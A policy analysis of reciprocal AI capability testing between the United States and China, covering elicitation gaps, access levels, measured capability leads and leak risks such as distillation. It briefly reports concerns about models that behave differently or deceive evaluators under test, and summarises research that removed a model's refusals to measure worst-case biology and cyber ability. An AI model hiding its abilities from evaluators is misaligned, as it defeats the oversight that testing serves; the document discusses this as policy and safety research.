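# Reciprocal AI testing between rival states with unequal models and unequal testing skill

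## What reciprocal testing is and why unequal states may refuse it

In reciprocal testing, two states each test the other's AI systems, or have a third party test them, to check that neither has crossed an agreed limit. The idea resembles arms control, where inspectors from one country visit the other's bases and count its missiles. There is little to count in an AI model, so inspectors need to find out what it can do, usually by setting it tasks and scoring the results.

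The two states are unlikely to be equals. The leading state has the stronger models, and the other is the following state. The capability lead is the gap between their best models, measured in test scores or months. Either state may be better at testing. Where such differences exist, the two states can give up and learn different amounts from the same access, so an arrangement with equal terms may still disadvantage one of them.

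### Tests, elicitation and red lines

A capability test is a set of tasks with a method of scoring. To measure skill at cyberattack, for example, a tester might place a model in a copy of a company's network, give it hacking software, and count the machines it takes over within a day. The score depends on both the model and the tester. A model that fails when asked once in plain words may succeed when the tester writes better instructions, adds tools, allows more computation and repeated attempts, or trains the model further on similar tasks. Specialists call these efforts to draw out a model's best performance "elicitation".

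The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a tester obtains and the best score the model could reach. Testers cannot measure the gap directly because they do not know the best reachable score. If a tester later finds a method that produces a higher score, the earlier gap was at least as large as the improvement, but the tester still does not know how much of the gap remains.

This matters for red lines, the agreed limits on what an AI system may be able to do or be used for. Suppose two states agree that no model may score above 50 out of 100 on a test of unaided cyberattack. (The scores here are illustrative.) A score of 70 shows that the model has crossed the line. A score of 48 doesn't show that the model complies, because a weak tester could get that score from a model capable of 80. One competent team can therefore prove a violation, but a low score is good evidence of compliance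 only if the testers were skilled enough to elicit the model's best performance.

A model may also score low because it performs worse under test than in use. Specialists in both countries recognise this problem. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, named systems whose behaviour may change under evaluation as a subject for US-Chinese technical exchanges. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express in September 2026 that version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document, lists models that deceive evaluators as a risk.

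A regulator can ask a developer in its own country for help with elicitation, but such help is harder to get from a rival state. The state that owns a model will often know best how to get results from it, and has an obvious reason to keep that knowledge from a foreign inspector.

### Kinds of access

How far a tester can close the elicitation gap depends partly on how much access the owner allows. Four kinds of access matter most, from the shallowest to the deepest.

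| Access | What the tester can do | What a low score may still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Querying | Send prompts to the model as the public meets it and read the answers | An ability that the developer's safeguards block |
| Querying without safeguards | The same, with filters off and with a version of the model that refuses little or nothing | An ability that appears only after further training |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples, perhaps on the owner's machines, and then test it | An ability that needs more training, or a different kind, than the owner permits |
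| Weights | Run, retrain and examine a full copy of the model | Whatever the tester lacks the skill, time or computing power to find |

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run and retrain it. Handing them over is close to irreversible. Zhao noted that once others have downloaded a model's published weights, the developer has little power to control or withdraw the copies. The same would presumably hold for a copy given to a rival state's inspectors, unless they could use it only on premises that the owner controls. Shallow access also carries some risk, because a tester can collect the model's answers in bulk for distillation, which means training another model on them so that it acquires some of the same abilities.

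Access also varies in timing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, has proposed that an independent evaluator work inside each laboratory with employee-level access while a model is in development. Zhao noted in the same interview that this is a proposal, not US regulation. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms and assess risks before launch, he said, but China's current rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory during development. A negotiator from either country who asked for such a role in the other's laboratories would therefore be asking for more than their own country's rules give an independent evaluator.

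### Where the United States and China stand

The US and Chinese governments moved towards regular talks on AI risk in 2026, and testing became a topic only late in those talks. In May, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that delegations at a summit in Beijing were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in September, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

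President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month produced a more formal arrangement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the statements that the White House issued on 25 September and the Chinese State Council on 26 September. The American statement uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. In substance, both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with a further round in November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents, but neither quoted passage mentions testing.

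The incident channel is for telling the other government about something that has already gone wrong, while a capability test is meant to find out what a model could do before it does it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the US broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent, a system that acts on its own through software, breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

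In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent previewed the leaders' next meeting and said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. According to the Chinese account of the talks, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI. The US had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that no details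 had followed on what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The public accounts do not make clear whether officials in Shenzhen exchanged any testing practices, as Bessent had expected.

Bessent made the most specific claim on the same day, telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. The two governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

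Even with those gaps filled, testing models would do little to verify this understanding, because it sets a red line on how they are used. A test can show that a model can select targets, but not whether a commander must approve the strike, which depends on how an army builds and runs its command system. Reciprocal testing suits limits on what models can do, and the two governments have not announced any such limits.

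iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, covers the newest relevant development as of 4 December, a meeting between the US government and American AI developers on the voluntary accord the developers signed in September. The developers undertook to set up internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and they want the independent committee that will oversee those teams to meet by 31 January 2027. These are domestic audits, not tests by a foreign state. As of 4 December, there is no public sign that the United States and China have agreed to any mutual access to models. Their leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

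Bessent's speech can easily be read as saying more than it does. When states exchange testing practices, specialists explain how they design tests, contain a model during a test and guard against misleading results, and each state applies the lessons to its own models. If a state instead gives access to its model, a foreign team sets the model its own tasks and sees the answers. Only access gives a state direct evidence of whether the other has kept a promise.

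At an October discussion at the Brookings Institution in Washington, reported by China Daily, Sheehan argued that technical exchanges could improve safety practices without immediately requiring binding restraints on both sides. Asked whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, flatly said no. He said the two countries perceive the risks differently and the data for such negotiations do not exist. His objection is also a fairly strong one against reciprocal testing, which requires both sides to agree on what to test for.

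Exchanging practices also has drawbacks. A state that explains its best elicitation methods gives up part of its advantage in testing, and methods that expose a dangerous ability may also help the other side get more useful work out of its own models.

### The argument for refusal

Suppose that the talks went further and one government proposed mutual access on identical terms, meaning that both states grant the same kind, depth and number of tests. There is a plausible argument that the leading state would turn the proposal down. It is a reconstruction, put together from worries that officials and analysts have voiced separately:

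1. One state has stronger models.
2. One state elicits better.
3. Mutual access costs the leading state more, because it has more to expose.
4. Mutual access teaches the leading state less, because it gets to examine weaker models.
5. Therefore the leading state will refuse identical terms.

On the first premise, Qian, who studies Chinese AI development at the research organisation GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones. That makes the United States the leading state, though the size of its lead is open to dispute. But the state with the stronger models may not be the better tester, because building a strong model and drawing out the abilities of an unfamiliar one are related but different skills.

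The difference changes what each side would find. In another illustrative example, the red line is again at 50. The leading state's model could reach 80 and the following state's model 60, so both have crossed the line. A strong testing team obtains nine tenths of a model's best score, and a weak team obtains six tenths.

| State with the stronger testing team | Leading state's result for the following state's model (best score 60) | Following state's result for the leading state's model (best score 80) |
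|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 54: violation found | 48: violation missed |
| Following state | 36: violation missed | 72: violation found |

If the leading state also tests better, it catches its rival's violation, while the rival's team misses the leading state's larger one. The following state then has a reason to refuse that the five steps leave out. It would submit to an inspection that works in exchange for one that does not. If the following state tests better, the leading state opens the stronger model to the more skilful team and is falsely reassured by its own team's results. The argument for refusal by the leading state is strongest in this second case.

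The table also shows that the fourth premise conflates compliance learning, which is finding out whether a red line has been crossed, with technology learning, which is finding out how to build or use better AI. A leading state may well learn little about technology from testing a weaker model but, if its testers are good, still learn a great deal about compliance. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former US officials think even talks about AI safety give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Their view is only indirect evidence about tests, because it concerns dialogue.

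American officials openly prioritise keeping the US lead. Bessent called it "of utmost importance" in May, and in November he described it as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, she got no clear answer. She concluded from US policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". A government that thinks this way would probably count even a small leak through testing as a loss.

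The conclusion still does not follow from the premises. The third and fourth compare the leading state with the following state, but a government deciding whether to sign compares its own gain with its own loss. Suppose the leading state values what it would learn at 10 and the harm from exposure at 6, while the following state's figures are 14 and 2 (again, these are illustrative). Consistent with both premises, the leading state loses more and learns less, yet it is still better off by 4 than with no tests. If the harm were 12, it would refuse. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the leading state's harm from exposure exceeds its gain, and a capability lead alone does not establish this.

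States that refuse identical terms might still reach a bargain. In his November speech, Bessent said he wanted a relationship with China based on "balance and reciprocity", and reciprocity does not require identical terms. Two states could agree on equivalent terms, under which each grants different access but both gain comparable assurance and neither gives up more than it is willing to.

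## Two separate leads: stronger models and stronger testing methods

The argument for refusal begins with the claims that one state has stronger models and that one state is better at eliciting what models can do. Researchers have measured the lead in models several times, though never exactly the lead a negotiator would want to know. There is less evidence on testing, and it shows that a change of method can greatly change a score, but not which country has the better methods.

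### How large the lead in models is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it used the index to compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Since January, the best open-weight model had trailed the best closed model by an average of four months and 8 index points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11 points).

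To convert scores into a lag in months, Epoch identified the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May. It then found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, and counted the days between the two dates. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is lenient, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central score to be higher.

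Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, illustrates the difference. Its index score is 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 153.5. On central scores, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind on the day it appeared. But the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, from 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and from 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the lenient rule may well count the two as level. The eight-point gap also looks larger than four months, since it is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

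The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the ability to carry out cyberattacks, which is closer to a red line than an index of general ability is. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models and found a lag of four to seven months.

Part of the evidence came from 70 short tasks in skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. A technical person with little security experience could do eighteen of them, while eight required ten or more years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (a token is a word or part of a word). GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier.

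AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks from start to finish without help. One exercise has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older that was not among the best at cyberattack even when it was new. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

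AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap on cyber tasks seems to have narrowed. Epoch's figure for the general lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. These trends don't necessarily conflict, because the methods differ. AISI counts back from the day an open-weight model is released, whereas Epoch averages over every day, including days when the best open-weight model is already months old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, has two newer figures. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber ability, and in September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

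Most of these estimates fall between four and seven months, but months are a poor guide to the difference in ability when the best models have just improved sharply. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, from two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. A joint test of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggests that they had not done so by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* rated the model "significantly below" the newest closed models. The test included 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running web code, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Kimi K3 could not manage the hardest levels of exploitation, though it beat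 GLM-5.2. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

A state with weaker models can also cross a red line, because a red line is a fixed level of ability. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet shipped to users into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An agreement banning that ability would have applied to a model from the state that was behind.

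### Why these figures are not the US lead over China

Epoch and AISI both compare open-weight models with closed ones, so their results don't directly measure the American lead over China. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, and some American models are open-weight, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4.

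The substitution did little harm in the spring of 2026, because the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, was also a fair stand-in for the best publicly available Chinese model. It scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, against 149.1 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. Moonshot then offered Kimi K3 to users from 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so K3 was a closed model in the meantime. The open-weight lag could also change without any change in Chinese capability. It would grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models, and shrink if an American company published the weights of a very strong model.

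Neither measure covers models that developers have not released. Epoch can score a model only when there are enough public benchmark results for it, and it acknowledges that leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models. Its table lists Google's AI co-mathematician, a system for mathematical research, as unreleased and gives it no score. AISI dates models by their release, which may come long after a company has finished training them.

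The size and direction of the resulting error are unknown. If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese ones, the real lead is larger than the published one. If a Chinese company or military laboratory has a strong unreleased model, the real lead is smaller. These are inferences, but they matter for reciprocal testing because red lines are meant to cover the kind of model that its owner judged too dangerous to release.

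The published figures have other known biases. According to Epoch, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores, which makes the measured gap too small. AISI describes a bias in the opposite direction, because it did not tune its methods to the two Chinese models and thinks its tests slightly understated what they could do as a result. Part of a measured lead between models can therefore come from how well the testers knew each model.

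### Prompts, software and computing power

Researchers knew early on that a finished model could be improved without retraining it from scratch. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published techniques and expressed each gain as the increase in training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and any further training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The review included no new experiments, and its figures describe models that are now several generations old, but the kinds of technique it covered are still in use.

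Prompts are the easiest part of this know-how to pass on because they are already written down. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction improved performance on many tasks so much that some reasoning models now receive it as standard. Because elicitation techniques can have such large effects, Bucknall and colleagues regard them as sensitive to share with a rival.

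Tools and surrounding software take more work. During a test, a program gives the model its task, runs the tools the model calls, and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still access. Anyone can copy a better program once it exists, but someone first has to notice that the current one is limiting the model's performance.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a case in which the test software lowered a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had done surprisingly badly at them. OpenAI staff went through records of the games and found that the official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also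 dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew past 175,000 characters.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it already used in its own products. One preserved the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, replaced old material with a summary. On the public set of games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. The fix was simple, but finding it took people who knew how the model normally worked. They also had a reason to look, because the same model had solved hard problems in mathematics and a low score on puzzle games seemed odd. A foreign inspector checking whether a model was below a red line might record a low score without looking for a cause.

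The effect was larger for OpenAI's next flagship model. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gave results from two kinds of test software. The standard version treats every company's models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative version uses the context management that the model's provider designed, which for GPT-6 Astra means preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tested the model at each setting for how much it reasons before acting. The best score was 62.7% with the standard version and 99.9% with the alternative.

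| Reasoning effort | Score, standard software | Score, provider's context management | Approximate cost, standard software | Approximate cost, provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
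| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two best scores come from different effort settings. With both at maximum, the difference is 36 points, and with both at low it is about 80. The standard software, which produced the poorer results, also cost more at every setting. If the red line on this test were 80%, a team that had only the standard software would have spent some $240,000 and cleared the model as below the line at all six settings, with no sign in its results that a better method existed.

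ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model explores and plans in small games with fixed rules, and a gap of this size on such games doesn't imply an equal gap on cyberattack or biology. ARC Prize produced both sets of results, so they don't compare a skilled team with an unskilled one. ARC Prize sensibly uses the standard software to compare different companies' models under the same minimal conditions, but checking compliance with a red line requires measuring the most a model can do with the best support available. Two states that agreed on neutral software because it seemed fair could therefore compare their models well but have poor evidence of whether either had complied.

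Another difficulty is that OpenAI controlled part of the better method. ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that the software preserves and depends on OpenAI's service to keep it. An inspected state could leave such a feature switched off or never mention it. Outsiders may sometimes manage without the owner's help, however. Strands Agents, a vendor of such software, claims that its own program raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%.

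A limit on computation per attempt seems easy to write into an agreement but is harder to choose. AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, on a fuller set of 96 tasks, and each Chinese model still matched the same closed models as before. GPT-6 Astra, on the standard software, did worse with low effort than with none. Sometimes more attempts do help, and then the right number of attempts depends on the attacker. A criminal who searches published code for flaws at home can fail hundreds of times at no risk. Someone breaking into a live system probably can't, because repeated failures attract attention. Testers have to decide which kind of attacker the red line covers before they can say how many attempts a fair test allows.

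### Further training and expert staff

The most demanding form of elicitation is to train the model further on what the test measures. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattack, to learn what a determined attacker might achieve with it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

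Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them while keeping its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it a mix of public and internal question sets. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. So they had another OpenAI model, o3, plant errors in procedures from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

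The retrained model scored substantially higher on many of the biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer and partly because it had become more capable. On a set of long written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained one scored above the human expert baseline. An inspector who tested only the released version would have measured little beyond its safeguards. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in procedures, and it scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's main biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk.

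The results for cyberattack were different. The team trained the model on 264 hacking challenges of the kind used in student competitions, gave it a command line with standard hacking tools, and blocked websites that contained the answers. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, neither it nor any other model in the comparison completed anything without hints. Training on worked solutions and letting the model choose among several possible next steps each added no more than four percentage points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones at least once.

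Wallace and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Most of the gain in biology came from ending the model's refusals and from browsing. The model never refused the cyber tasks, and browsing helped it make progress on them only 4% of the time. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early, and further training on hacking did little to fix these problems.

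This negative result is quite important for testers because it shows that a lead in elicitation can help a lot on one red line and almost not at all on another. In biology, a team that could not retrain the model would have missed much of what the model could do, while in cyberattack the same team would have scored nearly as high as OpenAI's specialists.

The cyber finding may not last, however. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, far below the best models of 2026, and a model with more latent skill might gain more from training. The team also did not claim to have reached the model's maximum performance. It said its training data were limited, its software was basic compared with designs in which a model delegates to copies of itself, and restoring biological material filtered out of the original training might have improved performance further.

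A manual could cover much of this, including the kinds of data, the order of the training stages, and the budget, but the rest would be hard to hand over. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the retraining relied on the company's "field-leading training stack", meaning the software and infrastructure it uses to train its own models. A state may know exactly what such a system does and still be unable to build one.

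Testing also depends on experts. For one of the biology tests, experts with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used and that nobody could find online, then invented errors for the model to diagnose. OpenAI kept 52 of the procedures after quality checks, and 12 other experts answered a set of the questions to provide a human baseline. A rival could copy the finished questions in minutes, but making a test for the next model would require the experts again.

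### Which state would test better

None of these results compares American testers with Chinese ones, so the second premise of the argument for refusal rests on inference. A state with stronger models has some advantages in testing, because its engineers have spent more time getting results from very capable systems and have the training infrastructure that the most thorough tests require.

The American side may also have had more practice on its rival's models. An American team can download GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, retrain it, and spend months studying how it behaves. A Chinese team can reach a closed American model only through an interface that the developer controls, so it cannot do the same. If the two states agreed to test each other now, the Americans would probably start with the better-prepared team.

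However, much of the know-how that OpenAI displayed concerned its own models, and reciprocal testing would have each team test someone else's. Published methods also spread quickly. OpenAI explained its two settings in July, and by September ARC Prize was running GPT-6 Astra with both. A state that is behind could therefore narrow the gap in prompts and software much faster than the gap in models, which takes large amounts of computing power to close. Expert staff and training infrastructure would take longer to acquire. I don't think this evidence shows that the US is the better tester on every red line, and it is quite possible that China has an advantage in some narrow field.

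### One red line, two testing teams

In the earlier example, with the red line at 50, a weak testing team missed the larger violation. A second example also covers teams of equal skill. Suppose the agreed red line is a score of 60. The leading state's best model could reach 75 and the following state's 65, so both are in breach. The leading state's testers recover 95% of a model's best score, and the following state's recover 75%.

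The following state's model then scores 61.75 (95% of 65) and fails, while the leading state's model scores 56.25 (75% of 75) and passes, even though it is the stronger model and the rules are the same. If the two states' testing skills are swapped, the leading state's model fails and the following state's model passes.

| Share of the best score that each team recovers | Following state's model (best 65) | Leading state's model (best 75) |
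|---|---|---|
| Leading state 95%, following state 75% | 61.75: breach found | 56.25: breach missed |
| Leading state 75%, following state 95% | 48.75: breach missed | 71.25: breach found |
| Both 95% | 61.75: breach found | 71.25: breach found |
| Both 85% | 55.25: breach missed | 63.75: breach found |
| Both 75% | 48.75: breach missed | 56.25: breach missed |

A team that recovers a share *r* of a model's best score *B* records *r* × *B*, so it finds a breach of the treaty's red line of 60 only when *B* is greater than 60 ÷ *r*. That threshold is about 63 for a team that recovers 95% and 80 for a team that recovers 75%. In the first row of the table, the leading state's testers therefore catch the following state soon after it passes 60, while the leading state can reach 80 before its rival's testers detect a breach.

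In the row where both teams recover 85%, only the leading state's breach is found, because its stronger model exceeds the limit by more. The following state's testers need to recover only a little more than 80% to find that breach, while the leading state's testers need more than 92% to find the smaller one. A lead in models therefore makes the leading state's breach easier to discover, though a lead in testing helps protect it from discovery.

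Real scores would be messier, because a team does not recover the same share of every model's ability on every test. At maximum effort, ARC Prize's standard software obtained about 63% of the best score anyone there got from GPT-6 Astra, and at low effort about 18%. Ordinary testing of gpt-oss on cyber tasks, by contrast, found nearly all the ability that retraining later revealed. Scores also vary by chance. On a test of 70 tasks with one attempt at each, a score near 60 would have a standard error of up to about 6 points, so a recorded 61.75 would be weak evidence for any accusation against another government.

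The testing states could correct scores for tester skill, but a team cannot learn its own recovery rate from tests on a rival's model, just as it cannot measure its elicitation gap. Suppose the following state's testers believe they recover 75% of a model's best score. With a limit of 60, they would treat any score above 45 as a breach. If they actually recover 95%, a model with a best score of 50 would score 47.5, and they would wrongly accuse its owner of a violation.

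## What the leading state could lose by being tested

A test can harm the state that submits to it even when it finds no violation. This worry underlies the third premise of the argument for refusal, that mutual access harms the leading state more because it has more to expose. Whether the premise is true depends on what a test would leak and how much of that a rival could get by other means.

Bucknall and colleagues, who study joint research on AI safety between geopolitical rivals, distinguish four risks of cooperation. It can advance the global frontier, making the best models anywhere more capable. It can advance one rival relative to the other. It can expose secrets outside AI, such as the layout of a country's digital infrastructure. It can also give a partner the chance to do damage, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software. A general advance brings both states closer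 to their red lines but leaves the lead roughly unchanged, so a state guarding its lead has more to fear from an advance that only its rival makes.

Bucknall and colleagues judge that it is harder for rivals to cooperate on evaluations and shared infrastructure than on verification mechanisms and protocols. A verification mechanism can just confirm or refute a claim that both sides already know, such as how much computing power a training run used. An evaluation is meant to discover something new, and may need sensitive tasks and methods to do so. Reciprocal testing uses evaluations to verify, so it carries the higher risk of evaluations. The ranking is based on argument, since nobody has measured the losses, and they do not conclude that rivals should avoid cooperating on evaluations.

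Six kinds of leak matter for a capability test. There is a fair amount of public evidence on distillation, but the rows on weights, design and safeguards are based mostly on inference from how models work.

| What leaks | Access that opens the channel | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Answers usable for distillation | Querying, and more so without safeguards or with the model's reasoning visible | Owner of the model |
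| Weights | A copy of the weights, or a visit that makes theft easier | Owner of the model |
| Design and running costs | Querying gives hints, fine-tuning gives more, weights reveal the design | Owner of the model |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Querying with the safeguards on | Owner of the model |
| Test tasks that show what a state fears or plans | Any test on the owner's machines | State that sends the testers |
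| Elicitation methods | Any test on the owner's machines | State that sends the testers |

### The dispute over distillation

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026, when its signals-intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly used grey-market resellers to get round regional restrictions. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reported that US officials also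 alleged that the copying strengthens China's military and cyberattack capabilities.

China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless the next day, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as common practice, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and attributes that performance to architectural changes.

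In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train its R1 and V3 models. That is hard to reconcile with the release dates, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies also claim that distillation made development timelines "significantly shorter", but they don't estimate by how much, and a negotiator would need that figure.

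Sources disagree about how much distillation transfers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both views appear in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records.

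The official's view may be wrong for a technical reason. Beren (2026), whose company Zyphra also distils, writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives a model a start, and that the biggest gains come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. If he is right, distilling a rival's answers saves time and money at an early stage but doesn't produce the finished ability. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes a compatible point in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He says blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, which refines how a model performs particular tasks. Flagship models also need large pretraining runs, which build their basic abilities and depend on computing power.

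The quantity and kind of output matter too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect on its next model, but saw much broader use by Moonshot (over 3.4 million exchanges) and MiniMax (over 13 million).

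A White House memorandum of April 2026 conceded that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they may look comparable on selected benchmarks. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes this, citing the cyber abilities of GLM 5.1. But even the newer GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in the British cyber tests, which fits the memorandum's claim better.

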